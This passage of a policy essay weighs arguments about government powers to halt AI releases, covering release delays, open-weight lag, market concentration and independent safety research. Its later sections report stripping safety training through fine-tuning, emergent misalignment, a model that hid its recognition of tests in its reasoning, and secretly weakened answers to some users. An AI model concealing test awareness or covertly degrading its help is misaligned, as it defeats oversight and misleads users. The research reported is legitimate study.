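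Apple gave a different reason for delaying its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, a competition law that might have forced it to open its products to rivals. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) thought the link between the law and the delay was unclear and asked whether Apple had strategic reasons. A company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it for a delay. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, so European users lost some months of access.

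Companies withheld these products because of rules on personal data and competition, which are not aimed at dangerous models. Data regulators can still halt a service. In 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. Meta's case supports the claim that legal uncertainty can delay a release, but we can't infer from it how much a power to recall dangerous models adds to that delay.

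*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, is the fullest count of such delays. It examines 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. According to Euronews (2026), 11 per cent of them reached Europe later than the United States or not at all.

GovAI found no publicly released model that companies had delayed or withheld in the EU and UK in the first five months of 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so delays should have increased if those duties had deterred releases. Companies did release some models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected users during those months. GovAI suggests that American national-security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

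The count is a limited test of the chilling argument. It ends before August 2026, when the Commission could begin to enforce its rules. It also compares Europe with America, so it misses models that developers were too afraid to publish anywhere. Companies that sell access also have a strong commercial reason to enter the European market, which volunteers who give away weights lack.

At least one owner of open-weight models has cited the AI Act as a reason for withdrawing them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face notice announcing the end of support for two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. The owner said it wanted to consolidate its range of models and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act.

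The models dated from 2022 and had newer replacements, so the company had a commercial reason to retire them anyway. The notice referred to compliance in general and did not mention fear of a recall. Other users had posted copies on the same site, so people could still get the weights. A researcher who relied on the official page to reproduce an old experiment would have had to find one of these copies and check that nobody had altered it.

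### Open models since the rules took effect

If the EU's duties had sharply discouraged open developers, use of open models might have slowed. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and found that total downloads rose sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. That period includes seven months of the EU's duties and the first two months of SB 53. Lambert and Brand campaign for more investment in open models, so they had no obvious reason to understate a decline.

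But downloads are a poor measure of how much developers publish. Someone who downloads an old model adds to the total even if its developer has stopped releasing new ones. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, for example, each still accounted for about a tenth of new adaptations on Hugging Face, although Lambert and Brand note that they had few releases in the preceding year. Automated systems also download the same small models repeatedly.

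Downloads of European models rose 2.5-fold over the year, compared with fourfold for American models and almost twelvefold for Chinese ones. Europe's share of new adaptations fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026. The AI Act may not be the cause, because American models had already overtaken European ones in 2024, after Meta released Llama 3. The European group also consisted of only two developers, Mistral and Hugging Face, so one company's products could account for most of the change. Chinese and American developers who offer models in Europe also have the same duties under the Act.

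We also can't yet use downloads to judge the effect of the June 2026 order, because Lambert and Brand's figures end in March. It would be better to count new releases each month, separating the developers most exposed to such orders from the rest. Even then, releases might fall because a company's product cycle had ended, or rise overall even though a few frontier developers had stopped publishing.

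Mojica-Hanke and colleagues provide more recent evidence about smaller publishers. They searched the documentation of every public model, dataset and application on Hugging Face as of early September 2026. Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million descriptive pages, known as cards, (0.033 per cent) mentioned the AI Act. Most of these briefly stated that the owner complied with the Act or that users were responsible for complying.

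Publishers on Hugging Face evidently write little about the Act, but they might still worry about it. People may discuss legal fears with a lawyer rather than on a public page, and those who decided not to publish have no page to search. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did find confusion about the law, though it didn't stop one owner from posting a model. The owner claimed that the model was exempt because its training had used fewer than 10²³ operations, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidance, not the Act.

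Papers and datasets are harder to study because a researcher who abandons a project for legal reasons usually leaves no public record. A good study would have to ask laboratories about their release decisions and the legal advice they received, and compare projects covered by a rule with similar ones that were exempt.

### Secrecy that companies choose

AI companies limited publication for their own reasons before governments had the powers now under discussion. In 2020 OpenAI published the size of its GPT-3 model and a breakdown of its training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted both, as well as the amount of computing used. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons and did not mention fear of a government order.

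The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, the company could hold back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before a paper could appear. Some staff said the company was also reluctant to publish results that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. If a new law had taken effect that month, someone counting DeepMind's papers might have blamed the law for any drop caused by the company's own policy.

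*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as their training data, computing and model use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new questions and scored a partly different set of companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

The timing makes it unlikely that fear of halt powers was the main cause of the drop. Scores rose while California's legislature was considering SB 1047 and fell after Newsom vetoed it. The EU's duties began in 2025, but they require companies to disclose more. Competition is a more likely explanation, since a rival can use details of a company's data and training methods. Companies may also fear copyright lawsuits if they reveal what they trained on.

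Companies in the same legal environment also behaved differently. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and the index suggests that they want to avoid a low score but see little advantage in a high one. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its transparency report.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75 per cent had some safety information. The amount depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity, which suggests that company habits matter a good deal.

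Commercial secrecy makes a chilling effect easy to overestimate or underestimate. A company that wants to keep a method from competitors may blame regulation for its decision not to publish, and one that fears a halt order may tell the public that its product is not ready. Commercial motives can also hide a chilling effect by increasing publication, as when a developer gives away model weights to win users from a rival.

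Critics can reasonably reply that a company's secrecy binds only that company. If DeepMind delays a paper on a new training method, a university that discovers the same method can still publish it, whereas a legal ban would apply to both. But for now, company policies account for more of the known restrictions on AI research than halt powers do. They also make university publication more important, because academics are often the only people willing to describe how a method works.

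### Whether clear rules reduce the effect

Supporters reply that legislators can prevent most of the chilling effect by writing clear rules and exemptions. A university that knows it is exempt has no reason to hire a lawyer before it posts a paper. SB 53 and the EU's rules for systemic-risk models both set numerical thresholds that few developers reach. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted similar concessions to open developers in SB 1047.

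GovAI's count provides some support for this reply. GovAI suggests that companies may have stopped delaying European releases partly because regulators had clarified how data-protection law applies to language models. But it also suggests that the reason may be that AI companies had grown from research groups into commercial organisations with experienced legal staff. Both changes happened over the same years, so the count cannot separate their effects, and neither change helps a small laboratory that still has no lawyer.

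Narrower laws have drawn less opposition. After the veto, Li helped write a report for California that, according to a profile by California Compute, directly shaped SB 53. California State Senate's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* describes other opponents of SB 1047 who backed a bill on voluntary testing the following year. This suggests that many critics objected to the design of SB 1047 and not to all regulation. But they may simply have preferred weaker rules, and their support is not evidence that anyone published more because the later rules were clearer.

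Exemptions also create some uncertainty. To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a developer must use a suitable licence and publish certain information about the model. Only 37.8 per cent of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form, according to earlier research cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. Some publishers probably think they are exempt when they are not. Unclear rules are likely to make these publishers break the rules by accident, and they might stop publishing later if the Commission began fining them.

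Clear thresholds would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the Commerce Department acted under a broad existing power and stated no test the company could have applied to its models beforehand. Other frontier developers have the most reason to fear a similar order. One remedy would be to let developers ask in advance whether a rule applies to them, as was planned for the voluntary scheme in Trump's executive order of 2 June. This would reassure a university only if officials answered quickly and could not easily reverse their answer after the university had published.

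## Whether halt powers concentrate AI in a few closed companies

Critics also argue that halt powers leave the most capable AI with a few large companies that keep their weights private. When a developer withholds a model for fear of a halt order, its competitors benefit. Obeying a licensing law costs a company about the same however many customers it has, so the burden is heaviest for small developers. Large companies can also afford to negotiate with officials. Open developers can't recall a model once they release it, so a cautious regulator will treat them most strictly. Critics expect these developers to close their models or give up, which would leave the best AI with the companies that governments allow to keep it.

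### From Howard's essay to Andreessen Horowitz

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free machine-learning courses and software, made an early and full version of this argument in July 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. Howard noted that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

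Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this of a pen or a computer. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore let the public use only a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the company's own staff keep access to the full model. Staff can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could. Licensing increases this advantage because newcomers need permission before they can match the leaders. It also invites regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

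Howard also thought the restrictions would fail because thieves could copy the weights, a large company could train its own model for about $100 million, and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train one. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of concentration, since thousands of companies could have afforded $100 million. Howard answered that the rich and the unscrupulous would get full access while everyone else obeyed the law. Leading models now cost several times as much to develop, so fewer companies could train their own today.

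That autumn Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, Futurism reported. He considered control of AI by a few companies the most dangerous outcome, according to The Decoder. Meta was then giving away its Llama models and stood to lose from a licensing law. Its interests have since changed, because it offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers.

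Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, said that licensing "would crush innovation" and that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. SiliconANGLE (2023) took the remarks from an Australian newspaper. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and licensing would leave those start-ups less to spend on their products.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an article in the academic computer scientists' newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who knew too little about the most capable models. It recommends that academics, companies and non-profit groups all develop and evaluate advanced models. Academics would gain funding and access from this, but they don't have an investor's stake in the outcome.

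Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned in June 2023 of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups, according to Fortune (2023). Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) make the firm's case in more detail in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, warning against "bans in disguise", meaning rules that never mention openness but that open developers can't obey. For instance, a law might require developers to revoke a user's licence, but open-source licences are irrevocable by definition.

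Ramaswamy and Perault also think the mere possibility of restrictions did harm, because it gave developers in 2023 a reason to choose closed releases over open ones. They partly blame this for China's lead in open models. They call the effect likely but don't name a developer who chose a closed release for this reason. Like Howard, they would regulate harmful uses instead of model development. Their firm's investments in start-ups give it a financial interest in keeping free weights available.

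### The investors' version

Investors make a separate argument about the speed of American companies and the value of their shares. David Sacks, a technology investor, made the argument about speed in June 2026, when he warned that delaying models such as GPT-5.6 put America's strategy for the AI race at risk. On this view, government reviews delay American laboratories while their Chinese rivals carry on.

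Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that laboratories constantly overtake one another and that this pressure has driven AI's rapid progress. Such competition also makes delays more harmful to developers. If a new model has six months before a rival surpasses it, a two-month review takes away a third of that time. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the new controls "hugely bearish", since investors might pay less for companies whose best products need official approval.

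Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained that it is hard to build "when there's a moving target". A law with a stated threshold and a deadline would address much of that complaint, even if it let the government stop a release. AI start-up founder Siméon Campos warned that laboratories might try to game any benchmark that decided whether the rules applied to them.

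The investors' argument is in tension with Howard's. If a government delays the leading closed models, open developers get time to catch up, which would make AI less concentrated. Such an order could help people who build on open weights while costing shareholders in OpenAI or Anthropic money. Critics can use both arguments against halt powers in general, but the effect of a particular order depends on whose models it stops.

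### What closed companies gain from regulation

Closed companies that favour regulation also have something to gain from it. OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, when it was the best-known seller of access to one. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told lawmakers that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but that they would still need "to comply with things". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected openness to become dangerous, but said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition for the company's decision to stop publishing its models.

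Anthropic would also gain customers if rules kept rivals' model weights off the market. It wants the same safety tests for open and closed models but, as with SB 1047, the tests could be harder for open developers to pass, because only closed developers can rely on filters.

The lobbying of 2026 only partly fits the theory that closed companies want strict licensing to keep rivals out. OpenAI said government-staged releases should not become the norm, and the draft bill Anthropic circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company that wanted licensing to keep rivals out would presumably ask for stricter rules. Critics could still suspect companies of a different kind of capture, helping to write weak rules for themselves. But a commercial interest in regulation doesn't make the safety argument false, just as LeCun's position at Meta didn't make his false.

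A closed company can also hinder its rivals without government help. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like distillation. It notified users when it did this for questions on other restricted subjects, but not when it suspected distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a think-tank article, reports that AI researchers called this an attempt to hamstring open-source research. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and began notifying users in these cases too.

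### Compliance costs and the treatment of open developers

Fixed costs do take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. A law that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.05 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. Most recent laws therefore exempt small companies from the more expensive duties. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom $5 million would be less than 1 per cent.

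Compliance also costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model. The cost would have mattered much more under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which required monthly tests at a far lower computing threshold. It could also matter if the FRONTIER Act attributed the original developer's computing to a small group that modifies a downloaded model.

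Anthropic's quick negotiations with the Commerce Department in June 2026 support the claim that large companies are better at dealing with officials. A volunteer group could hardly have negotiated as quickly. But large companies also attract more official attention, and the department has not sent a volunteer group a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

Regulators do have a reason to be strict with open developers. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers cannot take back weights once they publish them, so the decision to publish has to be right the first time.

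So far, though, the US government has treated closed models more strictly than open ones. Its only formal order stopped two closed models, and it requested a staged release of another. The White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed frontier models but no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency reviewed the evidence on open weights and recommended monitoring but not restricting them. The department later left them out of an AI export rule, as Ramaswamy and Perault recount.

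Open developers may face less strict treatment now partly because closed models reach dangerous abilities first. That treatment might become stricter once open models have the same abilities. Open developers would have more to fear from the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act if either let officials refuse to approve the publication of weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The argument also depends on how long closed companies can keep an ability to themselves. Researchers measure this lag as the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored as high. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index that combines several difficult tests. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model in the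 same data, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so there can be a large difference in ability even when the lag is short.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. By this measure, open models trailed by an average of four months. The average lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score, because the first method treats a small deficit as a tie.

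Open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is almost seven months of progress. This suggests that the four-month estimate understates how far open models lag. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. It estimated a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

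Government testers have concentrated on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model released seven months earlier. The institute had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models seemed to be catching up.

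The American centre CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, and judged its overall ability about equal to that of a closed model from December 2025, about six months earlier. In its full assessment, CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A joint British and American test also found Kimi K3 behind the leading American models in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. The testers used different tasks, so these figures don't show whether the gap has widened since July.

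Closed companies thus keep a new level of ability to themselves for roughly four to seven months, at least among released models. A law that stopped open developers at today's level would make this advantage last much longer. If the best closed models kept gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap would grow from 8 points to 36 in two years, more than the 32 points between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. But the best open models come from Chinese companies, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have this effect unless those companies also stopped publishing theirs.

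### Market shares and the newest open models

Ramaswamy and Perault write that open Chinese models made up as much as 30 per cent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. The figure comes from a study by their own firm and OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models. These developers are probably quicker than most people to try a cheap new model, and OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT app. Ramaswamy and Perault also report that 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million by January 2026.

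Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, cites a very different estimate, that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini together had about 87 per cent of the generative AI platform market in September 2024. That estimate is older, and predates the worldwide attention that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model drew in January 2025. Both figures could also be right, because closed companies can dominate the chatbots the public uses while open models compete for the developers who build other software.

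Open models may matter more for prices than for market shares. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open models cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than equally capable closed ones. One of them also found that open models' share of an online marketplace rose and fell with the models' relative prices and abilities, which suggests that customers treat open and closed models as substitutes. If a halt order removed open models, closed companies could probably charge more even if their share of the chatbot market hardly changed.

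American and European companies have continued to publish weights since the June order. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

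Evidently neither the order nor the bills before Congress persuaded these companies to keep their weights private. But critics worry about small developers, and Amazon is a large one that can profit from both open and closed models through its cloud business and its stake in Anthropic.

Some companies have stopped publishing the weights of their best models without the government ordering them to. Meta did this with Muse Spark. Alibaba built its reputation on open models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its servers, according to Epoch AI's data. Selling access to a strong model can be more profitable than giving it away.

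### Concentration without a halt power

Atkinson, who teaches business law at the University of Texas, disputes the assumption that open models break up oligopolies. Books3, a collection of books for training language models, became available in October 2020. Its creator thought it would let ordinary people compete with large companies. Almost five years later, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the few companies that still dominated the field.

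In Atkinson's view, large companies more often use openness against one another. IBM spent a billion dollars on the free operating system Linux to challenge Microsoft. Google gave away Android to compete with Apple's iOS, and the two systems now run almost every smartphone. Google and Meta also published the tools that most AI researchers use, so a generation of engineers learned to work with the companies' own systems.

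Large companies also control most of what an AI developer needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 63 per cent of the cloud-computing market. Meta has claimed computing power equivalent to 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and has offered some researchers pay packages of $10 million to $100 million. A university can download Meta's models but can't match these resources. Large companies have not needed a licensing law to expand. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

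Atkinson worked as a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer of open models, until January 2025. The article opposes special legal treatment for such developers, mainly in copyright and privacy law, and would exempt only genuine non-commercial research. It does not consider whether a government should be able to halt a model.

Atkinson compares the market values of technology giants before and after ChatGPT, but those values also reflect sales of advertising, phones and office software. Anthropic, a newcomer, has since reached a valuation of $965 billion, so the industry is open to some new companies. But Anthropic got there with closed models and with money from Amazon and Google, which supports Atkinson's point about capital.

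The objection doesn't refute the critics' whole case, because removing open models could make an oligopoly worse even if open models can't break it up. Android did not end concentration in the phone business, but without it Apple might have had even less competition. How much worse the oligopoly would get depends on how much customers rely on open models, and the studies of prices suggest that some customers would lose a lot.

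Lawmakers could also reduce concentration directly. Ramaswamy and Perault recommend public computing centres that researchers and start-ups can use cheaply, and point to projects in New York, California and Florida. Supporters of halt powers could endorse the same policy, since it lowers the cost of building a model without determining who may release one. They can also argue that officials can supervise a few companies more easily than thousands of unknown ones. Howard would answer that such companies could become more powerful than the officials supervising them.

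### What investors seemed to expect

If investors expect open models to reduce the profits of large technology companies, those companies' share prices should fall when someone releases a strong open model. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, studied how financial markets moved around 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and August 2025. The paper mainly examines American government bonds, but it also covers technology shares.

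Björkegren looked at the 15 trading days before and after each release. Releases often came so close together that one day could fall after an open release and before a closed one, which would make a simple average misleading. Björkegren therefore estimated a separate effect for each day before or after each kind of release, adjusted for the general market trend, and added up the daily effects.

The annual yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance. It remained in most further tests, including those using shorter and longer periods around each release, although the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the market's trend. A model's performance did not explain the pattern, nor did whether an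 open model was Chinese.

Investors apparently reacted differently to open and closed models, but the bond results don't show why. Investors might have expected open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects. They might also have expected open and closed models to have different effects on growth or the risk of catastrophe. Other news might also have moved bond prices around the release dates.

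The share-price results bear more directly on concentration, but they are weaker. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren added the releases of 2025, the difference turned slightly positive for Google and Amazon. Many of these results were not statistically significant. They are compatible with the idea that open models threaten the largest companies, but poor evidence for it. Björkegren disclosed an advisory fellowship at a Microsoft institute on the economics of AI.

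Such share-price movements are hard to interpret. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by a record $589 billion, but Atkinson notes that the shares later recovered and reached a new high. Someone who looked only at the first week would have concluded that an open model had badly damaged the leading chip company.

### Who gained and lost while Anthropic's models were offline

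Anthropic was the most obvious loser in June 2026, because it could not sell access to its two newest models. OpenAI and Google presumably gained some of its business, but OpenAI soon had to delay a model also. So far, halt powers have not created the cartel that Andreessen predicted, since the government restricted two of the companies that a cartel would have protected.

The way the government restored access favoured certain customers. Start-ups not approved for early access to Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 had to compete for a time against companies with better tools. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations before the order, so the government was extending a practice the company had begun.

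Chinese open developers may have gained too. Axios reported in late June that use of their models on OpenRouter had surged in recent weeks and that several were near the top of OpenRouter's rankings. But Axios attributed the increase to customers' efforts to cut costs, and the release of GLM-5.2 that month may also have contributed. To separate these causes, one could check whether use of the Chinese models jumped after 12 June and fell back once Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

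Foreign customers lost access because of a decision by a government they had no vote in. According to the Stimson Center article, other countries may therefore choose Chinese models to avoid depending on American ones. The article accepts that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right, but raises the concern that permanent restrictions would leave control of AI with a few companies and officials. A foreign company that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it throughout those 18 days, although that model would have been less capable.

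## Whether independent safety research needs downloadable models

Researchers can also study a downloaded model without anyone withdrawing or altering it during an experiment. Critics of halt powers say that independent safety research depends on such copies. If a government stops developers from publishing weights, they argue, outsiders will have to take a company's word that its AI is safe. Some research does need a downloaded model, but a good deal of testing requires only an account with the developer.

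### What researchers can do with weights

As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Interpretability researchers record these numbers and look for patterns that accompany a concept or a behaviour, such as deception. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the model's answers change. Tse and colleagues point out that an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a hosted model, does not give enough access for some of this work.

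Researchers who have the weights can also retrain a model to see which safeguards survive. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023 with less than $200 of computing. Such experiments don't always require weights, because some developers let customers fine-tune closed models on the developers' servers. Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. But the developer decides which training methods to offer, can inspect the data and can close the account.

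Supporters of halt powers could object that people study the removal of safeguards partly because developers publish weights, so the research would matter less if developers stopped. It would still matter somewhat, since users can also remove safeguards through hosted fine-tuning, and thieves might steal closed weights.

Downloadable weights also make it easier to check a published result, because other researchers can run exactly the same model years later. A hosted model may change or disappear. Anyone studying Fable 5 in early June 2026 lost access to it for 18 days, and it returned with a new safety classifier added.

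Researchers with hosted access can try to jailbreak a model, measure its abilities and compare its answers to different groups of people. They can also test the developer's whole product, which they could not do with the weights alone. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, are separate from the model, so researchers could not tell from a copy of its weights how well the classifiers work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting that favoured openness, describes safety as at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model.

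### Open models in recent safety studies

Some of the most useful recent work has used both hosted and downloadable models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. They found a weaker effect in an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

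Hosted access was enough to discover the effect but not to explain it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues retrained a smaller Qwen model, found a pattern of activations linked to the harmful answers, and greatly reduced those answers by suppressing the pattern. OpenAI's researchers, who have GPT-4o's weights, found a comparable pattern in it. Outsiders with only an ordinary account could not have found either pattern.

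O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), tested whether developers could make weights safer to publish by removing dangerous biology from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

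*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The filtering also removed many harmless documents. A company's published weights would not have been enough for the filtering study, because a finished model does not show how different data would have changed it. O'Brien's group needed the freedom to train its own models, which were far too small to reach the thresholds in the American bills.

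Casper and colleagues also credit the 2025 release of DeepSeek's R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Researchers can study small models without any company's help, but no university could have trained R1.

### How many papers use open weights

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) is the largest count of which language models researchers choose. It used automated classifiers to search 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that had used a language model since January 2023, rather than only mentioning one. In the first half of 2026, 87.2 per cent of the papers that used several model families included at least one open-weight family. Among papers that used a single family, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight one.

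These figures cover all research with language models, including a sociologist's use of a chatbot to sort survey answers. They also measure which models researchers used, not whether they needed them. GPT models appeared in 64.6 per cent of the papers that used several model families, so many papers used both open and closed models. Researchers may choose an open model because it is cheap or works well in Chinese, and Dunivin warns against treating the trend as a commitment to open science.

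*Position* (2025) gives a count closer to safety research: more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Llama to develop tools for testing models, resisting jailbreaks or interpreting activations. But the category is loose, since one of its three examples, Llama Guard, came from Meta itself, and another, LLAMAFUZZ, looks for bugs in ordinary software.

These counts suggest that a halt on new open weights would disrupt a large amount of research. They don't show how many of the projects would have been impossible with a hosted model, because nobody asked the researchers what they would have done without open weights.

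### What would remain after a halt on frontier models

A halt power aimed at frontier models would still leave researchers many models to study. The June order did not affect any of Anthropic's other models, and a government that blocked the next open release could not erase copies of earlier ones. Someone studying how fine-tuning damages safeguards could keep using a Llama or Qwen model already on the laboratory's computers. A law requiring permits to possess model weights, as the Center for AI Policy proposed, would threaten this work more.

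But old models become less useful. Among the papers Dunivin studied that used several model families, Llama appeared in 58.7 per cent in 2024 and 41.3 per cent in 2026, after newer alternatives had arrived. Open models now trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, and researchers restricted to the models they can download today would fall further behind each month. The loss to safety research would depend on whether findings from old models also apply to the strongest ones.

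The work on emergent misalignment is good evidence that some findings carry over, because researchers saw both the behaviour and a related internal pattern in open and closed models of different sizes. *Position* also reports that several tools developed with Llama later worked on proprietary frontier models. It proposes a law requiring frontier companies to publish small models that outsiders could study in place of the large ones. Such a law would preserve some research material during a halt, but regulators would need to regularly compare the small models with the large ones to check that they still behaved alike.

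There is also evidence that findings do not always carry over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that current methods are hard to scale to frontier models and often fail in unfamiliar conditions. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which data filtering reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but one version proved ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They think the details of the filtering may explain the difference, and do not know whether larger models require more filtering.

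Some risks may also appear clearly only in the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 often recognised when it was being tested, and did not always say so in its written reasoning. Anthropic found this partly by examining the model's activations. An evaluator who could read only the answers might mistake good behaviour during a test for good behaviour in general, and an older open model that rarely recognised tests would give little warning of the problem.

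A method for finding deception is therefore more likely to remain useful than a measurement of how deceptive a particular model is. Researchers could keep developing methods on old weights, but they would need access to new models to find out whether the methods worked. Supporters of halt powers can also question the value of the research a halt would prevent, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the assumption that interpretability makes AI safer largely untested. Critics can reply that testing this assumption requires giving outsiders more access.

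### How closed developers restrict outsiders

Outsiders who rely on hosted access must accept whatever the developer provides. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed on page 13 of the system card that it would secretly weaken some of the model's answers. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, preserved the original passage, which applied the measure to requests for help developing frontier language models. Examples included setting up the first stage of a model's training and designing AI chips.

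Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's answers to such requests less useful by rewriting the requests or altering the model's internal activity. Users would not know, and Fable 5 would not pass the request to another model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

The original system card lists distillation, hacking and biology as subjects on which the safeguards would be visible. The hidden measure was for requests about building frontier models, so the Stimson Center is mistaken in describing it as a downgrade for suspected distillation.

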